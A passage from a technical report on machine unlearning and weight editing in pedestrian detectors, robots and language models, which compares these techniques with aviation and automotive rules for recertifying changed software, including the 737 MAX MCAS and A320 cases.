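Their main case is a linear output layer on a frozen feature extractor, trained by least squares with a penalty on large weights. The ideal weights θ solve Hθ = B, where H and B are sums over the retain set. Deleting an example means subtracting its share from both sums. The software rounds every subtraction, so after many deletions the stored H and B no longer match the true ones.

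Suppose there is only one weight, and the true values are H = 4 and B = 12, so the correct weight is B/H = 3. If rounding has changed the stored H to 3.99, solving the stored equation gives about 3.0075. This weight satisfies the stored equation exactly, but it is off by 0.25%, which exceeds the 0.1% tolerance that Zhao and colleagues set.

ExecCert instead bounds the distance from the candidate weights θ̃ to the true solution:

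‖θ̃ − θ‖ ≤ ρ / (1 − δ)

The calculation uses P, an approximate inverse of H. The number δ is an upper bound on how far PH is from the identity matrix, and ρ is an upper bound on the size of P(B − Hθ̃), where θ̃ is the candidate solution. Both include an allowance for accumulated rounding. When δ is below 1, the error in θ̃ is at most ρ/(1 − δ). For example, if H = 4, B = 12, θ̃ = 2.9 and P = 0.24, then δ = 1 − 0.96 = 0.04 and ρ = 0.24 × (12 − 11.6) = 0.096. The bound is 0.096/0.96 = 0.1, which equals the actual error because the true solution is 3.

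Zhao and colleagues tested 9,000 sets of edited weights calculated from 32-bit sums. A check of only the stored equation passed all 1,703 sets known to be outside the tolerance, while ExecCert passed none of them. However, ExecCert's fast version at first approved only 4,838 of the 7,293 good sets. A slower version, which rebuilds its evidence at each release, approved 99.97% of them. With 64-bit sums, every result was within the tolerance and passed.

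The number format of the released weights can make compliance impossible. BF16, a 16-bit format common in AI hardware, rounds so coarsely that no set of BF16 weights could meet the tolerance. FP16 could, because it keeps more digits in the same space. Zhao and colleagues treat any re-encoded weights as a new file that needs its own check, so if a maker certifies the trained model and then compresses it for the car, the certification doesn't cover the compressed model.

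ExecCert also changed the decisions of existing methods. With Guo and colleagues' Newton-step removal on handwritten digits, it made retraining compulsory up to four deletion requests earlier. In one run, retraining came at the 273rd deletion instead of the 277th. ExecCert doesn't extend to whole deep networks, so it could cover at most the last layer of a pedestrian detector.

### Lower precision can restore forgotten knowledge

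Makers often store each of a deployed model's weights in 8 bits or fewer, a step called quantisation. Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that quantisation can undo unlearning in language models. After unlearning with methods designed to protect their other abilities, the models kept on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. After conversion to 4 bits, they had 83%.

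Rounding explains this. If the 4-bit format has steps of 0.1, an original weight of 0.52 and an edited weight of 0.54 both become 0.5, and the edit disappears. Methods that make small changes to limit side effects are the most likely to lose their edits this way. The same rounding applies to a detector, but the 83% figure does not transfer, because it depends on how large the edits were and how coarse the format was. An 8-bit format, for example, has 16 times as many levels as a 4-bit one.

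In *VLA-Forget*, Ranjan and Polyzou (2026) repeated the test on OpenVLA, the robot model that combines a vision encoder with a language model of 7 billion weights. They compared five unlearning methods and scored how poorly the model reproduced the actions it was meant to forget, so a higher score means better forgetting.

| Method | Forgetting score at full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit | Unsafe behaviour at full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
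|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damping | 78 | 76 | 72 | 17% | 19% | 23% |
| SalUn (edits only the weights most relevant to the forget set) | 89 | 87 | 78 | 12% | 8% | 10% |
| Gradient ascent | 93 | 82 | 80 | 5% | 12% | 16% |
| NPO (a gentler relative of gradient ascent) | 90 | 85 | 82 | 8% | 10% | 13% |
| VLA-Forget | 93 | 91 | 88 | 5% | 6% | 8% |

Forgetting weakened for every method, though far less than in the language models. Gradient ascent, which makes broad changes, lost more of its forgetting than damping did, so small edits were not always the most fragile. The change in unsafe behaviour matters more to a safety assessor. After gradient ascent, unsafe behaviour was three times as common at 4 bits as at full precision, which a test of the full-precision model would have missed. At reduced precision, Ranjan and Polyzou measured only forgetting and unsafe behaviour, so it is unknown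 how well the compressed robots performed their ordinary tasks.

### Later training can bring forgotten classes back

Developers usually keep changing a model after an edit, by adding new classes and fine-tuning on new data, and this can reverse the edit. *Knowledge Swapping via Learning and Unlearning* (2025) made three vision models forget five classes each and then taught them five new ones. The new classes were bird species for the classifier and the detector, and everyday categories for the segmentation model. The classes the detector forgot included people. In the table, mIoU measures how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones, and mAP is the usual summary score for detectors. Both run from 0 to 100.

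| Model and measure | Classes | Before | After forgetting | After learning new classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, accuracy | Forgotten | 84.4 | 0.4 | 80.8 |
| | Retained | 88.1 | 86.6 | 86.9 |
| Segmentation, mIoU | Forgotten | 68.3 | 2.3 | 49.4 |
| | Retained | 50.5 | 50.4 | 50.7 |
| Detector, mAP | Forgotten | 44.5 | 3.4 | 7.7 |
| | Retained | 55.4 | 54.9 | 55.0 |

The classifier recovered nearly everything it had forgotten. According to the researchers, forgetting mostly changed the later layers, which represent whole objects, while learning new classes changed the early layers, which pick out edges and textures. The later layers then received different inputs, so the changes that had suppressed the forgotten classes no longer worked. The reverse order was much safer. When the detector learned the birds first and forgot afterward, it scored 0.5 on the forgotten classes.

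Barez and colleagues describe a similar weakness in language models, which can relearn removed knowledge from a handful of examples. The vision result is in one way more troubling, because the later training was meant to teach something else. A maker that has unlearned data to meet a legal request would have to repeat its forgetting tests after every later update, even updates unrelated to the request.

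### Poisoned and mislabelled data

When an edit is meant to correct behaviour learned from faulty training data, the maker may have found only some of the bad examples. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel et al., 2024) studied this situation. Most methods worked only if the engineers had identified most of the manipulated data. Even retraining without the identified examples had this limit, because the model still learned the fault from the rest. Damping had some success when only a small portion of the manipulated data had been identified.

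Barez and colleagues cite that work when they write that unlearning can help remove the effects of poisoned data. But in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2024) tested unlearning methods against several kinds of poisoning in image classifiers and language models. The methods failed to remove the effects, even with a fairly large computing budget.

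Although retraining is the gold standard for privacy, it is therefore a reliable way to repair a poisoned model only if the list of bad examples is nearly complete. The maker can also test the repair more directly. In EASA's example of mislabelled helicopters, engineers can collect new pictures of helicopters and count how many the edited model gets wrong. That count is much more informative than any score on the poisoned training images.

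### What happens to the data the model should keep

Some change on the retain set is unavoidable, even if unlearning is perfect. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Interference-Aware Multi-Task Unlearning*, derive how the loss on one retained example changes if engineers retrain without the forget set:

change in loss ≈ ρ gᵀH⁻¹g_f

Here ρ is the size of the forget set relative to the retain set, g is the gradient of the loss on the retained example, g_f is the average gradient on the forget set, and H is the curvature of the loss on the retain set. The average effect is small if ρ is small. The loss rises most on retained examples whose gradients resemble those of the forget set, because training on the forgotten images had improved the model's performance on them. For the car maker, these examples are the images of other people in dark coats at dusk.

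Approximate methods do further damage. When Huang and colleagues applied existing approximate methods to vision models in which several tasks share the same early layers, performance on the retain set dropped by up to 25%. Driving software often has this structure, with one network feeding the detection of pedestrians, lanes and signs, so an edit to the pedestrian data could make the car worse at reading signs.

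Other researchers report almost no damage. *Targeted Unlearning with Single Layer Unlearning Gradient* (2024) edited one layer of CLIP to remove single classes, such as school buses or sunglasses. Accuracy on the target fell to zero, while average accuracy on the other ImageNet classes fell by 0.03% to 2.03%. In *Practical Continual Forgetting*, the Deformable DETR detector forgot ten classes after an update to 0.62% of its weights. Its score on those classes dropped from 43.9 to 3.2, while its score on the rest dropped only from 44.7 to 44.3. *Machine Unlearning via Null Space Calibration* (2024) even reports higher accuracy on the remaining classes than before the edit, which is plausible because a classifier that has forgotten a class has one fewer way to mislabel the others.

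These results are compatible with the large losses because the experiments used different methods. The gentle edits changed few weights, and the researchers had examples of the retained classes, which they used to protect the model's performance on those classes. The edits also removed whole classes, which is easier than removing some images of a class that the model must still recognise. Most importantly, the researchers reported averages, which can hide large losses on particular inputs.

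An experiment in *Practical Continual Forgetting* shows that average accuracy can hide a severe loss for a small group. A face recognition model trained to recognize 100 people was edited to forget 20 of them. For 5 of the 80 people it was meant to keep recognizing, the researchers had no images to use during the edit. With DER++, a method that protects old knowledge by replaying stored examples, average accuracy on the 80 fell from 73.5% to 61.5%. Accuracy on the 5 people without images fell from 70.9% to 9.6%, which accounts for less than 4 points of the drop in the average. GS-LoRA++ did far better, but accuracy on those 5 still fell to 60.9%. A car maker whose remaining data includes few wheelchair users faces a similar risk.

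Removing one class from a model can also impair detection of classes that often appear with it. *DitHub* (2025) builds an object detector with a separate module for each class, which makes removal simple. Removing a module mainly hurt detection of its own class, but "person" and "bicycle", both important in traffic, were not fully separated. The paper attributes this to the many pictures of people riding bicycles.

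### Confidence and unfamiliar inputs

The scores above can stay the same while a detector becomes unsafe. A detector attaches a confidence to each object it reports, and mAP depends only on the order of those confidences within a class. Suppose a detector gives two real pedestrians confidences of 0.9 and 0.6 and a false alarm 0.3. If an edit halves all three, the order and the mAP don't change, but a car that brakes only for detections above 0.5 would no longer brake for either pedestrian. Gradient ascent and training with random labels both lower confidence on the forget set, and the effect may spread to similar images. A maker therefore needs to measure calibration, how closely confidence matches the rate of correct answers, separately from accuracy.

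Unlearning may also weaken safety monitors that detect inputs unlike anything in the training data, for example when a car has left its operational design domain. These monitors rely on how the model arranges familiar inputs internally. *Don't Break the Boundary* (2026) argues that existing unlearning methods were designed for classification and do not preserve that arrangement. This is plausible, since an edit can greatly change the model's internal representation of an image without changing the class it predicts. Barez and colleagues also warn that unlearning can interfere with robustness, though they mainly have language models in mind.

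### Robots, trajectories and steering

A robot's mistakes affect its later actions, so small errors can accumulate during a task. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models*, tried to remove a specific fault in which their robots sometimes closed the gripper on empty air and then continued as if they were holding the object.

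The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder to find the fault inside the model. This second network breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They picked five features that were strong when the fault occurred and five that were strong in successful runs, and trained a small update to weaken the first group and strengthen the second. For comparison, they applied plain gradient ascent to the faulty runs.

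| Simulated robot | Version | Runs with the fault | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Original | 70% | 26% |
| | Gradient ascent | 84% | 0% |
| | Feature-based edit | 44% | 58% |
| π0.5 | Original | 40% | 42% |
| | Gradient ascent | 60% | 5% |
| | Feature-based edit | 23% | 54% |

Gradient ascent destroyed the robots' skills and made the fault more common. Training a model away from a wrong action doesn't teach it the right one. The feature-based edit clearly succeeded on average. It more than doubled one robot's success rate, and in 50 runs with a real robot arm it raised the rate of fault-free success by 20 percentage points. But Lee and colleagues also found that only 89% of the behaviour that had been correct before the edit stayed correct.

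Ranjan and Polyzou found a similar contrast on recordings from real robots. Task success was 78% after their selective method, 68% after damping and 40% after gradient ascent. Even the selective method lowered accuracy on retained behaviour by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. Limiting the edit to fewer parts of the model did not make it safer, since editing only the vision encoder led to weaker forgetting and 65% task success.

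Much less evidence exists for trajectory prediction, in which a driving system forecasts where other road users will go. *TraceHiding* (2025) describes itself as the first approach to forgetting trajectory data in neural models, but it deals with classifying recorded journeys, so its results provide little evidence about forecasting models. It does identify a difficulty that also applies to forecasting, because the points in a trajectory depend on one another. In traffic, different people's trajectories also depend on one another, so removing one pedestrian's path may leave traces in the paths of the drivers who braked for them.

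For steering vectors, the main evidence on reliability comes from language models. Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, found that the effect of the same vector varied greatly from one input to another. For several concepts, the effect was also unreliable when they reworded the prompt in reasonable ways. The percentages from these tests don't apply to a detector, but the reason for the variation probably does. A constant vector shifts one layer by the same amount for every input, but whether the decision changes depends on how close the input already was to the threshold. Suppose a detector reports a pedestrian when a score exceeds zero, and steering adds 0.5 to that score. A pedestrian at −0.3 is now detected, one at −2 is still missed, and a signpost at −0.1 becomes a false alarm. In a deep network, the later layers also respond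 to the shift differently for different inputs, so steering may raise the score for some and lower it for others.

### Damage from repeated edits

Deletion requests can keep arriving for as long as a model is in use. In the face recognition experiment with the five people whose images were missing, the researchers repeated the edit until the model had forgotten 80 of its 100 people, 20 at a time. Accuracy on those five changed as follows:

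| Method | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DER++ | 70.9% | 9.6% | 0.7% | 0% | 0% |
| GS-LoRA | 70.9% | 63.1% | 58.6% | 49.4% | 12.5% |
| GS-LoRA++ | 70.9% | 60.9% | 56.6% | 47.4% | 23.9% |

The decline was uneven. GS-LoRA, an earlier version of GS-LoRA++, lost between 4 and 10 points in each of the first three rounds and then 37 in the fourth. An engineer extrapolating from the early rounds would have expected a much smaller loss in the fourth.

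Later edits can also undo earlier ones. In the same researchers' test on 100 ImageNet classes, accuracy on the first 20 classes was 9.4% after DER++ removed them, but rose to 50.1% after it removed the next 20. The researchers suspect that the first edit relied on a shortcut, which the second reversed. GS-LoRA++ kept accuracy on the first group at 0.3%, so the problem depends on the method.

If a maker compares each version of the model only with the one before, each small loss can pass the test while the losses add up. Comparing each version with the original approved baseline would reveal the total. The maker also has to retest all the earlier forget sets, which is difficult if it has deleted the images.

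## What does aviation require when certified software changes?

When the FAA decides how significant a change to an approved design is, it must consider that change together with relevant earlier ones, so small changes can add up to a significant one. The US rules on design changes have no separate provisions for neural networks, so an edited model would go through the same process as ordinary software.

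Suppose the supplier of an autopilot computer wants to change one number in its software, the gain, which sets how strongly the autopilot reacts when the aircraft's nose is off its target angle. At the current gain of 0.8, the autopilot moves the elevator 0.8 degrees for every degree of error. Pilots find this response sluggish, so the supplier proposes 0.9. The supplier had tested gains from 0.6 to 1.0 for the original approval.

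### Minor and major changes

The supplier first has to classify the change as minor or major. Under section 21.93 of the US rules, published in eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates*, a change is minor if it does not appreciably affect airworthiness, whether through the aircraft's weight and balance, strength, reliability or operation. Every other change is major. EASA applies nearly the same test under point 21.A.91 of its rules.

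Whether a change is classified as major or minor determines how closely the FAA reviews it. For a major change, the applicant must submit supporting data, show that the change and the areas it affects comply with the requirements, and tell the FAA how it showed compliance. For a minor change, the applicant can get approval by a method acceptable to the FAA before submitting any data. This gives suppliers a commercial reason to classify changes as minor.

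The FAA (2003) dealt with this in an order to its certification staff, since cancelled. A supplier could ask the agency to approve its procedure for classifying changes and then apply that procedure to every change. Without an approved procedure, it had to propose a classification for each change and wait for the agency to agree. In either case, nobody was to install the changed equipment on an aircraft in flight service until the agency, or an engineer acting for it, had accepted a "minor" classification.

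One of the order's examples matches the autopilot case. A new gain might count as minor if it lay within a band that the supplier had already tested and the FAA had approved. A gain of 0.9 would probably qualify, but a gain of 1.1 would not. The FAA told its staff not to decide such questions by counting lines of code or using similar metrics. It also did not allow this approach for systems that had caused trouble in service or that operators now used differently.

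A tested band is much weaker evidence when several numbers change together. The same order covered software that airlines may modify themselves, including adjustable values called trims. The FAA generally did not accept testing each trim separately across its range, because this left the combinations uncertain. It normally accepted only sets of values that the applicant had verified together. Six trims with ten settings each give a million combinations, and an edit to a neural network may change millions of weights.

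### Software levels A to E

How much evidence the supplier needs depends on what could happen if the software failed. The main standard for airborne software is DO-178C, from the US standards body RTCA. Its European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes the same text as ED-12C. The FAA accepts DO-178C as one way, though not the only way, to show that software meets its regulations (*Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )*, 2017). The standard has five levels, each with its own number of objectives.

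| Level | Worst effect of a software failure | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: usually loss of the aircraft and many deaths | 71 |
| B | Hazardous: a large loss of safety margin, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 |
| C | Major: a significant loss of safety margin or a much higher crew workload, possibly with injuries | 62 |
| D | Minor: a slight loss of safety margin or slightly more work for the crew | 26 |
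| E | No effect on safety | 0 |

"Major" and "minor" describe failures in this table, but they describe changes in the previous rules. A supplier can therefore make a minor change to level A software or a major change to level D software.

EASA links the two scales in its guidance on point 21.A.91. Where a failure could have major or worse effects, a change to the executable code of level A or B software is a major change, unless the change only varies a parameter within a range the maker verified for the earlier approval. For level C, such a change is major only if it alters the code deeply, for instance to adapt it to a new processor. If the autopilot software is level B, the new gain of 0.9 falls under the parameter exception.

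### Which edition of the requirements applies

Airworthiness requirements become stricter over the decades, and an aircraft may have been approved under a much older edition. The changed product rule, section 21.101 of the US regulations, determines which edition applies to a change. By default, the change and the areas it affects must meet the requirements in force on the application date. The applicant may use an earlier edition if the FAA finds that the change is not significant, that it does not affect a given area, or that meeting the newer edition would be impractical or add little to safety.

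A change is automatically significant if the product no longer keeps its general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind its certification no longer hold. AIA (2022), a report from the US aerospace industry's trade association, lists four levels of change, from least to most extensive: minor, major but not significant, major and significant, and major and substantial. A substantial change is so extensive that the applicant needs a new type certificate.

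The new autopilot gain is clearly not a significant change, but a model edit might be, even if it changes few weights, because of the criterion about assumptions. Suppose an authority approved a runway detector partly because its training images covered dawn and dusk. If the maker then removes the influence of most of the dusk images, the edit arguably invalidates an assumption behind the approval. The FAA can also impose special conditions when a change has a novel feature that existing requirements do not adequately cover, and a neural network could well be such a feature.

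The FAA also considers earlier changes at this stage. FAA (2022), the agency's guidance on the changed product rule, has a section on the cumulative effects of sequential changes and another on removing changes. The accumulated changes are used only to help determine which edition of the requirements applies. A separate analysis determines what the supplier has to test again.

### What the supplier has to check again

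Section 12.1 of DO-178C covers software that a maker modifies or reuses. The maker must reverify the changed software and every area the change affects. To find those areas, it reviews the safety assessment for the change and traces the effects through requirements, data flow, control flow and timing. The section also covers moving software to another aircraft, changing the processor or development tools, and raising software to a higher assurance level.

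This study, called a change-impact analysis, saves effort because whatever the change does not affect keeps its existing approval. In its 2003 order, the FAA counted software as unaffected if it had not changed and if analysis of control flow, data flow, memory and timing showed that the change did not reach it. If the change reached a component without altering it, the component's interfaces and functions had to be tested, but the supplier did not necessarily have to measure again how much of the component's internal code the tests exercised.

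The FAA's guidance on change-impact analysis has moved between documents. The detailed text was in FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2003), which the agency cancelled on 29 March 2018. The replacement, FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018), omits chapters 5 to 16, including the one on change-impact analysis, because the FAA had either covered their topics in two advisory circulars or dropped them. The circular on DO-178C is the more authoritative. For software approved under earlier editions of the standard, it tells the supplier to work out the extent and impact of a modification, do the verification that the analysis calls for, and summarise the results in its certification documents. The other circular, FAA's *Best Practices for Airborne Software Development Assurance* (2017), was still listed by the FAA as active in August 2026. It describes its contents as best practices and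 "not intended as guidance".

The cancelled order is still useful because it is unusually specific and, unlike DO-178C, which RTCA sells, it is public. It listed ten analyses. The last column of the table, which is not from the order, gives the likely result of each analysis for the autopilot gain.

| Analysis | What the supplier examines | Gain changed from 0.8 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Traceability | Requirements, design, code and tests connected with the change | The requirement on response speed and its tests |
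| Memory margin | Whether enough memory remains free | No effect |
| Timing margin | Whether tasks still finish on time | No effect |
| Data flow | How components exchange data | No effect |
| Control flow | The order in which components run and call one another | No effect |
| Input and output | Load on data buses and hardware interfaces | No effect |
| Development environment | Compilers, linkers and other tools | No effect if the tools are the same |
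| Operational characteristics | Gains, filters, limits, data checks and fault handling | Stronger elevator movements |
| Maintenance requirements | Whether the change creates or alters mandatory checks | No effect |
| Partitioning | Barriers that keep one part of the software from disturbing another | No effect |

Eight of the ten analyses find no effect, because the program still performs the same steps in the same order and in the same time. The gain matters only because it affects how the aircraft behaves. A supplier that examined only the structure of its code would miss this effect, which is the only one a pilot would notice.

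The order also listed signs that a change could reduce safety. Some were numerical, such as having less than 5% of memory or 10% of processing time in reserve, or having to redo more than half of the analysis of links between components. Others concerned the aircraft and its crew, such as new hazards, smaller safety margins, more work for the pilots, or different warnings and displays.

The list in the best-practices circular is shorter. The FAA suggests that the supplier name the released baseline on which it is building, summarise the changes, and describe the problem reports it intends to resolve and any new functions. The supplier then considers changes to the following items and describes the impact of each:

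- the software level;
- the development or verification environment;
- the software processes;
- tools, including new versions of existing ones;
- the processor, other hardware and their interfaces;
- configuration data, especially when the change switches functions on or off;
- interface characteristics and input and output requirements;
- requirements, design, architecture and code, including parts that the change affects but does not alter.

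The numerical warning signs and the separate entry for operational characteristics are gone. Configuration data is a useful addition because a supplier can change an aircraft's behaviour through a data file without changing the program. DO-178C calls such files parameter data items.

Before modifying older software, the supplier must also look at how that software has performed. Under the circular on DO-178C, the FAA expects the supplier to plan how to resolve safety-related service problems and to correct any known faults in its development process. The supplier may keep working to the older edition of the standard that applied to the first approval, but only if it has maintained its original plans, processes and development environment and can still use them. That condition would probably be hard for the maker of a learned model to meet, because its development environment includes a training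 pipeline that engineers may have rebuilt several times since the first approval.

To finish the autopilot change, the supplier reruns the tests that the analysis identified, perhaps first on a test bench and then in a simulator or in flight, and records the results. If any of the tests are for certification credit, FAA staff or their delegates check that the equipment under test matches its documents. According to the FAA, they verify that the supplier took the right files from its controlled library, followed the approved instructions for building and loading them, and can show matching version numbers and integrity checks in the unit. The approved design includes both the source code and the executable object code, which is the program in the form that the aircraft's computer runs. An assessor would want similar checks on the compiled version of an edited network.

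### How MCAS grew on the Boeing 737 MAX

The procedure only works if the maker correctly judges the effects of its change. Boeing misjudged them with the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a software function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a falsely high reading from one sensor, which measured the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. MCAS did not use machine learning.

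Boeing first designed MCAS for rare manoeuvres at high speed. It acted only when both the angle of attack and the load on the aircraft were high, and it could move the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, by about 0.6 degrees. In 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, where the stabiliser must move further to have the same effect. Boeing removed the load condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

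Boeing did not submit certification documents to the FAA that detailed this revision, according to a 2020 report by the US Department of Transportation's inspector general. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the revision, but key certification engineers told the inspector general that they did not. In 2019, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities, had found that Boeing did not update its certification documents as the function changed.

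The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had classified MCAS acting when it should not as a "major" failure, two steps below catastrophic. The classification relied partly on simulator tests in which pilots had to counter the stabiliser's movement. The tests did not reproduce the faulty sensor that could cause the movement, so the pilots never faced the false stall warning and the conflicting speed and altitude alerts that the same fault would set off.

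The revision had a large effect on the aircraft, because one faulty sensor could now trigger a powerful nose-down command near the ground. A list of the modified items would have made the revision look small, because it was mostly a new limit, a removed condition and a wider range of speeds. The signs in the FAA's 2003 order, such as altered limits and reduced safety margins, fit this case well, so engineers had the concepts to recognise it. But the documents some FAA engineers relied on described an earlier version of the function.

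Boeing revised MCAS before the FAA approved the 737 MAX, so the revision was not a change to certified software. But the aircraft as a whole was a changed product, approved as an amendment to a 1967 type certificate. The joint review recommended that authorities revise the changed product rule so that they evaluate every change in the context of the whole aircraft. For a model edit, this would mean comparing the model's outputs before and after the edit and also examining what the car or aircraft does with them.

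### Why airlines returned to older software on the Airbus A320

The A320 case involved software already in airline service. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 briefly pitched down without a command from the crew. Airbus identified a malfunction in one of the elevator and aileron computers, which help control pitch and roll, as a possible contributing factor. It concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data that the flight controls need. The vulnerability was linked to one version of the computer's software, which again involved no machine learning.

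On 28 November, EASA issued an emergency directive requiring airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the next flight, apart from a few flights to reach a place where they could do the work. EASA warned that the fault could, in the worst case, move the elevator far enough to overload the aircraft's structure. Airbus said about 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected. Most needed only the previous software version, while some older ones needed different hardware. By 1 December, Airbus reported that fewer than 100 still needed the work.

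The difficulty in this case was foreseeing a rare condition. A new version can meet all its functional requirements in ordinary tests and still handle corrupted data worse than the old version. Counting the altered lines would not reveal this weakness, nor would comparing the two versions under normal conditions. To find it, engineers would have had to test both versions under the rare condition, or analyse how each one detects and contains bad data.

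The remedy was quick because the previous version still existed, was already approved and had been in service for years. Returning to it was also a change to the aircraft, but most of the evidence for that change was already available. A maker that had edited a model to erase personal data might not be allowed to restore the earlier weights. It would then need another safe fallback, such as switching the function off.

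### EASA's guidance and proposals for learned models

EASA's most complete guidance on learned models is the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. EASA can refer to the paper in individual certification projects until formal rules exist. The paper's central idea is learning assurance, in which EASA asks for evidence about the data and the training process as well as the finished model, because engineers can't trace weights to requirements.

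Software development is usually drawn as a V, with requirements and design on the way down and tests on the way up. Learning assurance turns it into a W by adding a second V in the middle. The applicant defines the conditions in which the model will operate, then collects and checks data to cover them. The applicant then trains and verifies the model, converts it into the version that will run on the aircraft's hardware, and verifies that version again. An edit to the weights falls near the middle of the W, so every later step would need at least a review.

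The paper also extends configuration management to learned models. The applicant identifies, versions and archives the data sets and the tools that processed them, and controls changes to them, as it would with source code. The reason, according to EASA's (2026) summary for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, is that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process" behind it.

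If the training images are part of the controlled configuration, a maker that deletes 2,000 of them as part of unlearning has changed its baseline before it edits any weights. It also has to reconcile the duty to archive the evidence behind an approval with the duty to erase personal data. It could keep a record of which images it removed and why, without keeping the images, but it could then no longer reproduce the original training run.

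The paper offers much less guidance on changes after approval. Its table of contents has no heading for them, and an applicant would have to combine its objectives with the ordinary rules on major and minor changes. EASA does expect the applicant to keep monitoring the system in service and to use the data to reassess its safety, which could reveal that the model needs an edit or that an edit has done damage.

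EASA's November 2025 proposal, NPA 2025-07, begins to turn this guidance into rules and also responds to the EU's AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers systems that assist people or work in teams with them, trained with or without labelled data. EASA explained in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that certified systems may not learn during operation. Makers are to train them offline and introduce updates "through controlled and documented change processes", with in-service monitoring for declining performance.

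That principle permits weight edits, but it does not specify how large an edit can be before the maker needs a new approval, or which tests the maker must repeat. EASA's 2026 summary has a similar gap. The agency warns that AI systems may be sensitive to model updates and includes change management in the evidence that authorities should consider, but none of its suggested questions for applicants is about reapproving an updated model.

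The rules are still some way from final. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that comments on the proposal had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA released a draft third issue of the concept paper. According to EASA's announcement, the draft adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and knowledge. It also extends the guidance to advanced automation with little or no human intervention.

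EASA may approve the first AI systems before the rules for them are in place. *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* (Dubois) lists runway-overrun warning systems as the likely first applications, followed by traffic detection. When a manufacturer first updates such a system already in service, EASA will have to decide in practice what a controlled change process must include.

### The industry standard in preparation

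A joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE International, a US-based engineering standards body, is writing a counterpart to DO-178C for machine learning, numbered both ARP6983 and ED-324. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA by SAE International and EUROCAE, described the seventh draft. The draft covers only models trained offline on labelled data, and only for uses up to level C. It excludes information security and human factors. A second issue will add techniques such as reinforcement learning.

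Progress on ED-324 has been slow. The first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited more comments that August and September. The committee planned a second SAE ballot for March 2026 and publication in June. At the end of July, however, the working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed the document as a draft with a target date of 30 June.

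The committee's reasons for writing a new standard also explain why the existing change rules are hard to apply to an edited model. A learned model's detailed design comes from training, and SAE International and EUROCAE acknowledge that nobody can trace that design directly to functional needs. Traceability was the first of the FAA's ten analyses and one of only two that found anything for the autopilot gain.

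The draft treats a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or neither, so a partly reverified model would have no separate status. The limit to level C would place learned models under the more lenient part of EASA's guidance on classifying changes, where only a deep change to the code is major. Nobody has defined "deep" for weights, and a count of altered weights would not be an adequate definition, since even a rank-one edit to a single matrix can change many decisions.

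## What do road-vehicle rules require when driving software changes?

A car maker in Europe has to work out whether each software update affects any of the vehicle's type approvals, and to involve the approval authority if it does. A maker in the United States doesn't need permission to release an update. In China, makers must file their updates with the government, and some updates need its approval. These legal duties mostly cover who must be told about a change and when. Engineering standards give more detail on what to check again, but a maker has to follow them only if a law, an authority or a contract requires it.

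The hypothetical car maker that must remove the influence of 2,000 winter images from its pedestrian detector is an awkward case for all of these rules, because most updates fix or add something, while this maker hopes drivers will notice no difference.

### A weight edit counts as a software update

UN Regulation No. 156 (UN, 2021) came into force in January 2021 and covers cars, trucks, trailers and farm vehicles that permit software updates. It defines software as the part of an electronic control system that consists of "digital data and instruction". Weights are digital data, so they fall under this definition. A change to configuration parameters also counts as an update. For example, if a maker steers its model with a constant vector and stores the vector's strength as a setting, changing that setting is an update.

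A maker needs a certificate for its software update management system, meaning the processes by which it plans, checks, records and delivers updates. It also needs approval for the vehicle type, which must, among other things, protect updates against tampering. The UK's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, says in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that this process differs from conventional vehicle regulation because it relies on audits. The agency assesses the maker's management system and interviews the people involved. The Dutch authority, RDW, says in *Software updates* that it or a designated testing organisation audits the system before RDW deals with the vehicle itself.

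The certificate lasts at most three years, though existing vehicle approvals remain valid if it expires. The authority can check the system at any time and withdraw the certificate, and the maker must report changes that affect it. A maker that starts editing weights after years of releasing only retrained models has arguably made such a change, because the process the authority audited had no step for finding an edit's side effects.

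This audit matters a great deal because the authority examines how the maker judges its updates, and the maker then judges each one itself. If the maker's process accepts an unchanged average score as proof that a detector is unaffected, the maker will judge every later edit without checking for changes that the average hides.

### What the maker has to establish before an update

Regulation 156 requires the maker to have processes for the assessments below. The right-hand column, which is not from the regulation, gives likely answers for the edited detector.

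| What the maker must identify | Edited pedestrian detector |
|---|---|
| Other systems that depend on the updated one | Emergency braking, and any other function that uses the same detections |
| Which vehicles will get the update, and whether it suits their hardware and software | Cars with the computer for which engineers compiled the new model |
| Whether the update alters parameters that define an approved system or that the authority used to approve it | Unclear, because the approval documents may describe the detector without mentioning its weights |
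| Whether it adds, alters or enables functions that the car lacked at approval | None intended |
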